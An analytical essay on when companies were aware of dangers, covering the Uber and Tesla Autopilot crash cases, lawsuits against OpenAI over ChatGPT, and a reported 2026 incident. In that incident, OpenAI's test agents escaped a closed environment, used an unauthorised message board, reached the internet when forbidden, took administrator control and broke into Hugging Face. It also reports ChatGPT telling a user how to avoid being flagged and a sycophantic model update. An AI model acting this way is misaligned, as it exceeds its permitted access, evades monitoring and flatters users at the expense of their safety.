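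Miller's email is the best lead to such a person. His complaint about operators closely resembled what happened in Tempe, and he sent it to the people who ran the programme. The email would be strongest as evidence against an executive who also knew that Uber had removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's braking, and so knew how much depended on one badly supervised person. A prosecutor would still need to show that the executive had read the email by 18 March. Uber also had only five days to investigate the complaint, although it could have paused the tests while it did so.

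Uber's ban on operators using their phones while driving would have been a stronger defense if managers had regularly checked the videos. The NTSB criticized Uber partly for relying on operators to follow its procedures without finding out whether they did.

The evidence that Uber was negligent is strong. Experts on automation had long known that people are bad at watching for rare failures, and Uber had footage that would have shown how its operators behaved. But the company settled with members of Herzberg's family, so no civil jury decided how to divide the fault between Uber and Vasquez.

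### The Florida crash and the driver's fault

A civil jury divided the fault for Benavides Leon's death. Autopilot can keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead, but the driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

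On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his new Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a mostly unlit two-lane road that ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

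McGee admitted he hadn't been looking. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that it would not stop for stop signs. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds at 62 mph. But he also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Autopilot shut off when a driver repeatedly ignored warnings to pay attention. This had happened to McGee 23 times in three months. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and turn Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash it had already shut off once, and one more warning would have shut it off again. Tesla's data showed this pattern, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

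### The recommendation Tesla did not answer

The NTSB had investigated a fatal 2016 crash involving another Tesla on Autopilot. It recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. It sent its report to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not respond.

Tesla told owners in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but McGee was still able to use it on Card Sound Road. The plaintiffs' expert said Tesla had the technology to prevent this by geofencing the feature, which means restricting where it works based on the car's location.

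The plaintiffs, Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo, went to trial on claims that Autopilot was defective and its warnings inadequate. They could win compensation without proving recklessness, but punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which Florida defines as conduct "so reckless or wanting in care that it constituted a conscious disregard or indifference" to people's life, safety or rights. In cases against carmakers, Florida's Supreme Court has compared the required disregard for life to manslaughter. Florida's test is closer to Texas's than to California's, though its wording encourages jurors to infer the company's state of mind from how bad its conduct was.

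Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages. She thought jurors could find that Tesla was able to geofence Autopilot but refused, despite the warning, in order to develop its product and increase its profits.

Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports that on 1 August 2025, after about seven hours of deliberation, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share $42.57 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reports that McGee had settled separately and that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

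Blaming McGee more than Tesla is consistent with punishing Tesla more. The percentages divide responsibility for this crash, while punitive damages depend on what Tesla knew about the danger and how it responded. A company could consciously disregard the risk that some drivers will stop watching the road, even if each of those drivers is mainly to blame for his own crash.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash by speeding with his foot on the accelerator while he felt around for his phone. It also said that no car in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

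This is a strong argument about causation. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had at the same junction. One expert thought he reached for the phone because he trusted the car to cope, but McGee had not said so. The expert also had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. A Tesla survey in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

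Tesla also argued that it had met every industry standard and that no car sold in 2019 had all the safeguards the plaintiffs wanted. These points help to show that Tesla was not indifferent but, as in the *T.J. Hooper* case, they do not rule out liability. The plaintiffs needed only one safeguard that Tesla should have adopted and that would have prevented the crash.

On awareness, Tesla said its engineers had expected some drivers to misuse Autopilot and had designed warnings to prevent it. In August 2016 it introduced the rule that turned Autopilot off after repeated warnings. It argued that the trial showed, at most, that experts disagreed about whether it had done enough. Tesla's response counts against recklessness, but McGee's 23 cut-outs suggest that the August 2016 rule was easy to get around. The cut-outs are weaker evidence of what Tesla's managers knew, because the car could record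 the pattern without anyone looking at the data, much as U-Haul's database recorded a truck with "no parking brake".

In February 2025, another Florida court had accepted much of Tesla's case in *Tesla v. Banner* and barred punitive damages over a 2019 crash that killed the driver of a Model 3, Capriel (2025) reports in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. The court found that the driver's widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew Autopilot would cause death or serious injury. Tesla had stressed that the driver was a software engineer who repaired his own cars (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2025).

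Bloom said the *Banner* court had ruled at an earlier stage and without the evidence she had about Tesla's knowledge of the danger, other carmakers' ability to avoid it, and Tesla's own ability to fix it. This fairly distinguishes the two court records, but it is less clear that the underlying facts differed. Both crashes happened in 2019, after the NTSB's recommendation, so Tesla's knowledge can hardly have changed much between them.

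In February 2026 Bloom let the verdict stand. According to Insurance Journal, she said the evidence "more than supports" it and found no new arguments in Tesla's motion.

The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Tesla still blames the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs say the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

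The punitive award could be reduced even if the finding of gross negligence is upheld. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The cap is $387 million, well above the award, if it is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, but $127.71 million if it is based only on Tesla's share, as the company argues. Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama's and Georgia's, has asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to $42.57 million, the same amount as its share of the compensatory damages.

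### Is a public warning better evidence than a private one?

A company would find it hard to deny receiving a recommendation from a public body, because the recommendation has a date and an addressee and anyone can read it. An employee's email may stay secret until a leak or lawsuit reveals it, and the recipients may say they never opened it. Miller's email became public nine months after Herzberg's death.

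An employee often knows more about a danger than an agency does. An agency usually learns of it after a crash, while someone inside the company can see the near misses and minor accidents before anybody dies. Miller knew how often Uber's cars were getting damaged and how managers treated bad operators. The NTSB's recommendation applied to several carmakers' systems, but it named a specific remedy, which was to limit where those systems worked.

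With both kinds of warning, a court still has to decide whose knowledge counts. Where the law requires actual awareness, an email to a named executive can be better evidence of it than a letter to head office.

A company can also reasonably disagree with an agency. The NTSB investigates accidents but can only recommend changes. NHTSA, which regulates car safety, can require them, and Tesla says NHTSA ultimately rejected this recommendation. But the letter Tesla relies on dates from June 2020, more than a year after the crash, so it can't explain Tesla's earlier conduct. NHTSA's later criticism of Autopilot, which led to a recall in December 2023, is equally poor evidence of what Tesla knew in 2019. Bloom left the recall out when she decided that the plaintiffs had enough evidence to seek punitive damages.

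Tesla would have been in a better position if it had answered the NTSB at the time and explained why it thought geofencing was unnecessary. A reasoned reply would have been evidence that someone had considered the danger and believed the existing safeguards were adequate. Silence can mean either that managers dismissed the warning or that they never discussed it. Tesla had well over a year to respond before McGee's crash, whereas Uber's executives had five days.

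Even a very public warning can be hard to put before a jury. Federal law bars claimants from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a suit for damages over a matter mentioned in it. The bar would plainly have covered the Tempe report if Herzberg's family had gone to trial, but it applies less obviously to the earlier Tesla report, which concerned a different crash. Tesla said after the trial that the NTSB report was one of several "cornerstones" of the case for punitive damages that had "crumbled away". So the fact that Bloom relied on the recommendation before trial doesn't prove that it persuaded the jury.

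### When does a better average justify a known failure?

Car crashes killed 36,560 people in the United States in 2018, and the NTSB told the Senate that most of the crashes could be directly linked to human error. A system that drives better than people could save many lives even if it occasionally killed someone in a way that a human driver would not. Tesla argued similarly in its motion that a safety feature may encourage a few reckless drivers while protecting "countless others".

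In law, this argument mostly concerns whether the risk was justified, and preventing a larger number of deaths is a very good reason to take it.

The average is the wrong comparison, though, if the company could have fixed the known failure. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would kill 100 people, an automated system would kill 70, and the same system with a cheap restriction would kill 60. Releasing the unrestricted system saves 30 lives compared with human driving, but ten people die whom the restriction would have saved. The company can't justify those ten deaths by pointing to the 30 lives saved, because it could have saved all 40. The Pinto's ordinary overall death rate was a poor defence for the same reason.

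Tesla had a good reason to leave Autopilot available on roads like Card Sound Road if it made those roads safer, because geofencing would then have led to more deaths. If Autopilot made those roads more dangerous, a good record on motorways would not justify leaving it available there.

Simple crash rates are not enough to tell whether an automated system is safer than human drivers. Suppose the two are equally safe, with one crash per million miles on motorways and four on other roads. If the system does 90% of its driving on motorways, it will average 1.3 crashes per million miles. If human drivers do 40% of theirs there, they will average 2.8. The system will look more than twice as safe, even though it is no safer than human drivers on either type of road. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla's published safety figures misrepresented the true accident rates, and Tesla denied any deceit.

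A fair comparison would use similar roads, weather, cars and drivers. It would count crashes that happen just after the system switches off, as Autopilot did 1.65 seconds before McGee's car hit the Tahoe. It would also have to account for how drivers behave when they trust the system, because a car that steers well may still cause deaths if its driver stops watching. And it should count harm to people outside the car, who never chose to use the system.

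Showing that an automated system causes fewer deaths than human drivers requires a great deal of driving. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and in 2018 there was roughly one death for every 88 million miles. An automated system would have to cover about 260 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. A lower rate of minor crashes could be detected sooner, but might not mean fewer deaths.

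Uber could not have used this defence in the same form, because its car was a prototype that needed a human to catch its mistakes. It could have argued that testing would eventually produce a safer system. This might justify some risk to the public, but Uber could have learned just as much with a second operator in the car.

The same reasoning applies to the dispute over whether verdicts like Tesla's discourage innovation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, joined business and insurance associations in a brief arguing that the award is based on current industry standards instead of those of 2019 and will discourage innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages better and safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Fewer companies will offer features that make driving safer overall if courts punish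 them for doing so, but if courts punish only the failure to add a cheap safeguard against a known danger, the easiest way for a company to avoid liability is to add it.

A company that wants to rely on a better average should also have the evidence for it before releasing the system. Later data may show that the decision turned out well, but not that the managers had a good reason for it at the time.

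## ChatGPT's short safety tests, doubtful testers and lawsuits

Tesla blamed its fatal crash on a driver who was feeling around for his phone. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, similarly blames the user in many of the lawsuits against it, because a chatbot can usually cause a death only through what a person does after talking to it. The plaintiffs say OpenAI ignored warnings.

Those warnings varied widely. In May 2024 OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model, reportedly after one week of safety testing. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers thought something was wrong. In June 2025 it banned a user over violent conversations but did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

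### One week to test GPT-4o

The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week to meet its launch date, over employees' protests. Futurism, which summarised the report, quotes an unnamed person familiar with the launch as saying, "We basically failed at the process." The same person said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff. An unnamed member of OpenAI's preparedness team said practice runs had left enough time to finish the tests, but that the work had been "squeezed" and the team had decided not to repeat it.

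These accounts are compatible, because a team can finish every planned test in a week and still have no time to investigate a surprising result.

A short test is weak evidence that managers were aware of a danger. They can infer from its shortness that they know less than they would like, but not that the model is unsafe in any particular way. On Treiman's view, executives might still be reckless if they saw that the unknown risk could well be large. But if the preparedness employee is right, they probably thought the model had passed.

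The tests also covered different harms from those alleged in most of the lawsuits. They were meant to prevent "catastrophic harm", and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a later mistake, gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of what such tests cover. Most of the people suing OpenAI say that ChatGPT encouraged a suicidal or deluded person over weeks or months. Another fortnight of testing for biological weapons would probably not have revealed that behaviour. Similarly, Halliburton escaped liability for its bad cement mixture on the Deepwater Horizon because a good mixture would have failed too.

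A better criticism is that OpenAI ran the wrong kind of test. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents infer from OpenAI's August 2025 system card for a newer model that the company had tested GPT-4o on self-harm by asking one question per conversation. GPT-4o scored 100% that way, but 73.5% in conversations with several rounds. If the questions in the longer conversations were also harder, length alone doesn't explain the drop.

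The lower score appeared nearly four months after Adam died. It is good evidence of what a better test would have found in 2024, which helps to prove negligence, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew of the weakness. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI said it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations. When it learned this could decide whether the company was reckless or negligent. If staff understood the weakness before April 2025 and didn't fix it, they were aware of a specific defect in a product that teenagers were using. The Raines don't claim to know the date, but they say OpenAI found out either during the rushed testing or in the months afterwards.

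### The update that flattered people

OpenAI has been unusually frank about its April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model tried to please users by flattering them, agreeing with their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal probably rewarded agreement, because people often like answers that agree with them.

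Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. But some of the experts who talk to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Managers therefore had to decide whether to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone, and they released it because users had reacted well. OpenAI now describes that decision as "the wrong call".

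The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Withdrawing the update within days is good evidence that OpenAI's managers cared about the problem once they recognised it. GM, by contrast, took 20 months to announce a recall after its engineers linked the ignition switch to the airbags. The update played no part in Adam Raine's death, because he died two weeks before it.

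### How much should a tester's unease count?

A measured failure is much better evidence of awareness of a risk than an uneasy feeling, because it has a date, a number and usually a limit set beforehand. GM's switch fell below a written minimum, and the gauge on the Deepwater Horizon did not read zero when it should have. Anyone who saw those readings learned of a particular fault. A manager who hears that a chatbot feels slightly off has not learned of any danger to life, and can release it without consciously disregarding one. So if OpenAI's account is accurate, the April launch was not reckless.

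OpenAI may well have been negligent in overruling its expert testers. It says it uses them to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss, so it had good reason to listen when their opinion conflicted with those results. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2025) calls overruling them the biggest mistake of the launch. The user trial was also a poor way to detect flattery, because flattery pleases people. The men on the Deepwater Horizon made a similar error by trusting a kill line that was probably clogged.

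OpenAI thought this update was too minor to announce, so it would have lost little by delaying it a few days to find out what was bothering some testers. A company can't wait until no tester has doubts, since some will have them about almost any release, but a short delay was reasonable here. A proper test would also have been a reasonable precaution. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, by someone whose team had built tests for AI misbehaviour, argues that OpenAI definitely should have had one for sycophancy, though it also raises the question of how much such a test would have shown.

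OpenAI wrote the account itself and had a reason to make the warning sound vague. The testers' original notes would be better evidence, especially if any tester mentioned vulnerable users.

OpenAI wrote in its account of 2 May 2025 that this kind of behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional reliance, so from then on it could no longer claim ignorance of the general danger. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. People who came to harm in those nine months have a stronger case than the Raines do that OpenAI was aware of the danger. OpenAI can answer that it had withdrawn the version that prompted the warning, much as Stockton Rush could have said that the objections to the Titan concerned an earlier hull.

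### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, wounded many others and killed herself.

OpenAI admits that its abuse-detection system had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. It also confirmed that staff had considered referring her to the police but decided that her conversations did not warrant it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). OpenAI banned the account, but she opened a second one (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.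 British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

The main dispute is over what the reviewers concluded. The Standard cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had debated whether to act. The families allege that OpenAI's safety team judged her a credible risk of gun violence and that the company overruled the team, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI gave her instructions for opening a new account after banning her.

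OpenAI says the first account did not meet its threshold for calling the police, but sources quote that threshold differently. The Standard quotes "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". The families' lawyers at Edelson PC quote "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. A credible plan for an attack at an unknown date would meet only the first version. A court would need to know which version the staff applied in June 2025.

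### A warning about one person

Every large chatbot company knows that some of its users are violent, much as U-Haul's managers knew that old brakes fail. The alert about Van Rootselaar's account was far more specific than this general knowledge or a complaint that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o too quickly.

OpenAI did not learn from the alert where or when she would attack. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had banned her for discussing an attack on a well-known shopping mall, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. A person can be reckless without knowing who the victims will be, as the Colorado drunk driver was toward the children in the other car. But the missing details affect how serious the threat looked and what the police could have done about it.

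OpenAI could also have had a legitimate reason for setting a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Suppose that one in 500 users whom it bans for violent conversations would go on to attack someone, and that reporting them would prevent a quarter of those attacks. OpenAI would have to report 2,000 people to prevent one attack, and 1,996 would never have attacked anybody. If experienced reviewers could pick out a group in which one in 20 would attack, it would need to report only 80. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer's judgment that a threat is credible should count for much more than an automated alert.

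The ban does little to help OpenAI's case. Like the employer in *People v. Reagan*, OpenAI responded to a danger it knew about. But that employer tried to keep workers away from the pipe, while closing an account only keeps a user away from ChatGPT. If the managers believed that she might shoot people, a ban was not a reasonable response to that risk, though they were negligent at most if they didn't believe it.

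A lawsuit by an anonymous woman, Jane Doe, involves an even more specific warning. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges that OpenAI deactivated her former boyfriend's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says human reviewers restored it the next day, after looking at records that named people he was targeting and included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". When she then reported him herself, she says, OpenAI acknowledged that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict him. OpenAI said it was reviewing her claims and had suspended the relevant accounts. If she is right, OpenAI had a human review, named targets and a warning from one of the victims, so it could hardly say that it knew only of a general risk.

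### Did OpenAI have to tell the police?

Under American law, people who know about a danger generally have no duty to warn others or prevent someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. California's best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and he later killed her. The state's supreme court held that when therapists know, or should know, that a patient is dangerous, they must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

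The husband of a Tumbler Ridge victim has relied on the therapists' duty. In November 2026 OpenAI replied that it should not have to meet that standard (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT has a therapist's licence, and a court may not want to extend the rule to a company with hundreds of millions of users. On the other hand, OpenAI had a dozen employees to help assess one user, which is more help than most therapists have with a patient.

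The families may do better to rely on ChatGPT's replies to Van Rootselaar, because people who help to create a danger can owe a duty to its victims without any special relationship. Global News cites Mother Jones's report that the replies included advice to present violent scenarios as fiction so that she would "never get flagged again". If the logs confirm this, the families could argue that OpenAI helped to create the danger as well as staying silent about it.

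### From carelessness to intent

In their original suit, the Raines accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market. They amended it in October 2025, and their lawyers' *News Alert* (2025) announced that the theory had changed from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. They cited new evidence that OpenAI had twice relaxed ChatGPT's rules on self-harm before Adam died.

From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI issued a new rulebook instructing it to let people feel heard, encourage them to seek support and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of banned content to a heading about taking extra care. The Raines say OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking. They allege that Adam's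 use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 in April, and that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%.

OpenAI certainly meant to change its rules, but that doesn't mean it intended or expected anyone to die. The May 2024 rules required ChatGPT to offer crisis resources, and the February 2025 rules still prohibited it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Somebody could honestly believe that a suicidal teenager is safer with a sympathetic reply than with "I can't answer that". The 2022 rule was also narrower than the Raines suggest, since it did not clearly cover a person who only wanted to talk about how he felt. OpenAI had a respectable reason for relaxing the rules if it wanted to help such people, but a bad one if it wanted to increase use. The rulebooks alone don't show which reason it had, but internal messages from the time would.

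The February 2025 rules are more useful as evidence of awareness. Like Ford, OpenAI had put a risk in writing, in this case that ChatGPT might cause harm simply by following a user's instructions, such as a request for advice on self-harm.

The amendment changed the Raines' accusation but kept the same seven legal claims as their original *Complaint* (2025), including negligence and product liability. Ostrovsky (2025) reports that proving intentional misconduct could increase the damages. But California already allows punitive damages for a conscious disregard of people's safety, so the Raines don't need to prove intent to get them. By alleging intent, they may have made their accusation easier for OpenAI to deny.

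Another plaintiff, Allan Brooks, says ChatGPT drew him into delusions. His *Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2025) similarly describes the short testing of GPT-4o as an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". It also alleges that OpenAI knew some users would suffer depression and psychosis. With enough users, even a rare harm becomes practically certain to happen to someone, as it did for the lift managers. According to the Raines' lawyers, Altman has estimated that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. He gave that estimate after Adam's death, and it counts people ChatGPT failed to save, not people it harmed.

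### The states join in

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state's attorney general accused the company of ignoring internal and external warnings and accused Altman personally of an "utter disregard for the risk to human life", according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Those words describe recklessness or worse, but the claims include negligence and deceptive business practices, which can be easier to prove than recklessness.

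On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. Their main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. The states allege that OpenAI kept releasing models without enough testing even though whistleblowers had made the dangers clear. Iowa added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents, over which California has also sued.

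In a suit over a death, the plaintiff has to connect the missing tests with the harm. A state accusing OpenAI of misleading the public can use the short testing to argue that the company had no basis for its reassurances, even if more tests would not have saved any particular person.

Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three private suits that month, with claims ranging from negligence to manslaughter and deliberately encouraging suicide. One is by the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026. Manslaughter is a crime, and a family can't prosecute OpenAI for it, so the label will matter only as part of a civil claim. Deliberate encouragement is the hardest claim to prove, because the family would need evidence that somebody at OpenAI meant to encourage him, not just evidence of what its software produced.

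### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's strongest defence is usually causation. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it blamed Adam's death at least partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Adam had told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, long before he started using it. A troubled history makes causation harder to prove, but it doesn't excuse a company whose product makes a vulnerable person's condition worse.

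In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three beginning in November 2025, and that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports these figures and the provincial government's count of more than 29,000 messages, so OpenAI and the province may be counting different things. The families allege that police had previously taken guns from her home. This supports their argument that officers would have taken a call seriously, but it also shows that earlier police involvement had not removed the danger.

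In three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues more broadly that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when a criminal misuses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That second defence would be much harder to make about Van Rootselaar, because OpenAI's staff had already discussed whether she was dangerous.

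OpenAI also says that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If courts agree, the plaintiffs can still sue for negligence but lose their claims of strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. The company also argues that the Constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech. The judge in an earlier case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

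Finally, OpenAI says it has since become better at detecting repeat offenders and has strengthened how it escalates threats of violence. It also told the Canadian government that it would report Van Rootselaar's first account if it found the account today, according to a repost of a news story, *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. These changes may protect people in future, but they can't justify the decision in June 2025.

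Bowen Wan's parents received a similar answer when they sued in October 2026, alleging that GPT-4o gave their daughter, who had epilepsy, a plan for stopping her medication. OpenAI said it had since withdrawn the model, which it did a day after her estimated death. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused the death. The Habibs' case will be a better test of the newer safeguards. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that on 30 March 2026, more than six weeks after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, their son asked ChatGPT about ending his life. He died 23 days later, and his parents say nobody alerted them.

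### What the judge has decided

OpenAI wants British Columbia's courts to hear the Tumbler Ridge cases, because the attack happened there and the witnesses and most of the records are there. The plaintiffs chose California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Canadian courts generally award less for pain and suffering and seldom impose large punitive damages, so the location could affect the cost to OpenAI as much as a finding of fault would. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is handling the cases in San Francisco, scheduled a hearing on the location for 17 December 2026.

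Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December a California judge rejected most of OpenAI's requests to keep documents secret, along with its argument that disclosure might harm the Canadian police investigation. She ordered the plaintiffs' full complaints to be made public on 8 December, except for instructions for making weapons and one person's name. She gave the two sides about three weeks to propose redactions to the complete chat logs.

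Her order calls ChatGPT's responses to Van Rootselaar "a central issue" but does not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. The logs from the first account will show what the reviewers could have read in June 2025. To prove recklessness, the families will also need the reviewers' messages or testimony about what they thought the logs meant and what they told the managers who decided not to call the police.

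## The warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

A year after OpenAI's staff debated whether to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker, they began to see warnings about the company's own models. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks by themselves, in a closed environment. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July 2026 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

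Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Any fault lies in how people ran the tests and let them continue, and how serious it was depends on what they understood at the time. Staff had noticed part of the problem three times in the seven weeks before the attack.

### What each group saw

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI set out what its staff had noticed before the attack:

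| Date | Who | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using an unauthorised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | On-call security staff | Agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages and probing OpenAI's internal network | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
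| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took it offline, revoked the agents' access and blocked the known weaknesses |

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on OpenAI's systems on 19 July led staff to discover the next day that their own agents were probably responsible for the incident.

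The people who made these observations don't seem to have shared them. OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July compromise did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. As with GM, their combined knowledge is better evidence of negligence than of recklessness.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They therefore did not test what OpenAI says about May and June.

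### "Could have" and "should have"

The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the signals "should have" done so.

The difference between "could have" and "should have" matters in law. When OpenAI says it could have responded sooner, it admits only that it was able to, but "should have" comes close to admitting negligence because it suggests that a reasonable company would have done so. Together, OpenAI's two sentences seem to satisfy both parts of H. L. A. Hart's test for when inattention deserves blame.

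Both sentences, however, include a caveat about hindsight, which is reasonable given how much knowing about an accident distorts people's view of the earlier risk. But the team that saw forbidden internet access in May did not need hindsight to know it was forbidden. OpenAI also says in the blog post, without mentioning hindsight, that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings "contributed to this incident". That statement would help a claimant prove causation as well as carelessness.

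Neither document contains an admission of recklessness. The report says that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the responsible leaders. If nobody had told the leaders, they are like U-Haul's managers, who never saw the repair record. If they had been told the facts but didn't understand their significance, they are more like the lift managers who never did the multiplication, and could be reckless under the Second Restatement.

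### The employees who wrote to executives

The most serious evidence of awareness comes from a New York Times investigation by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack. They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

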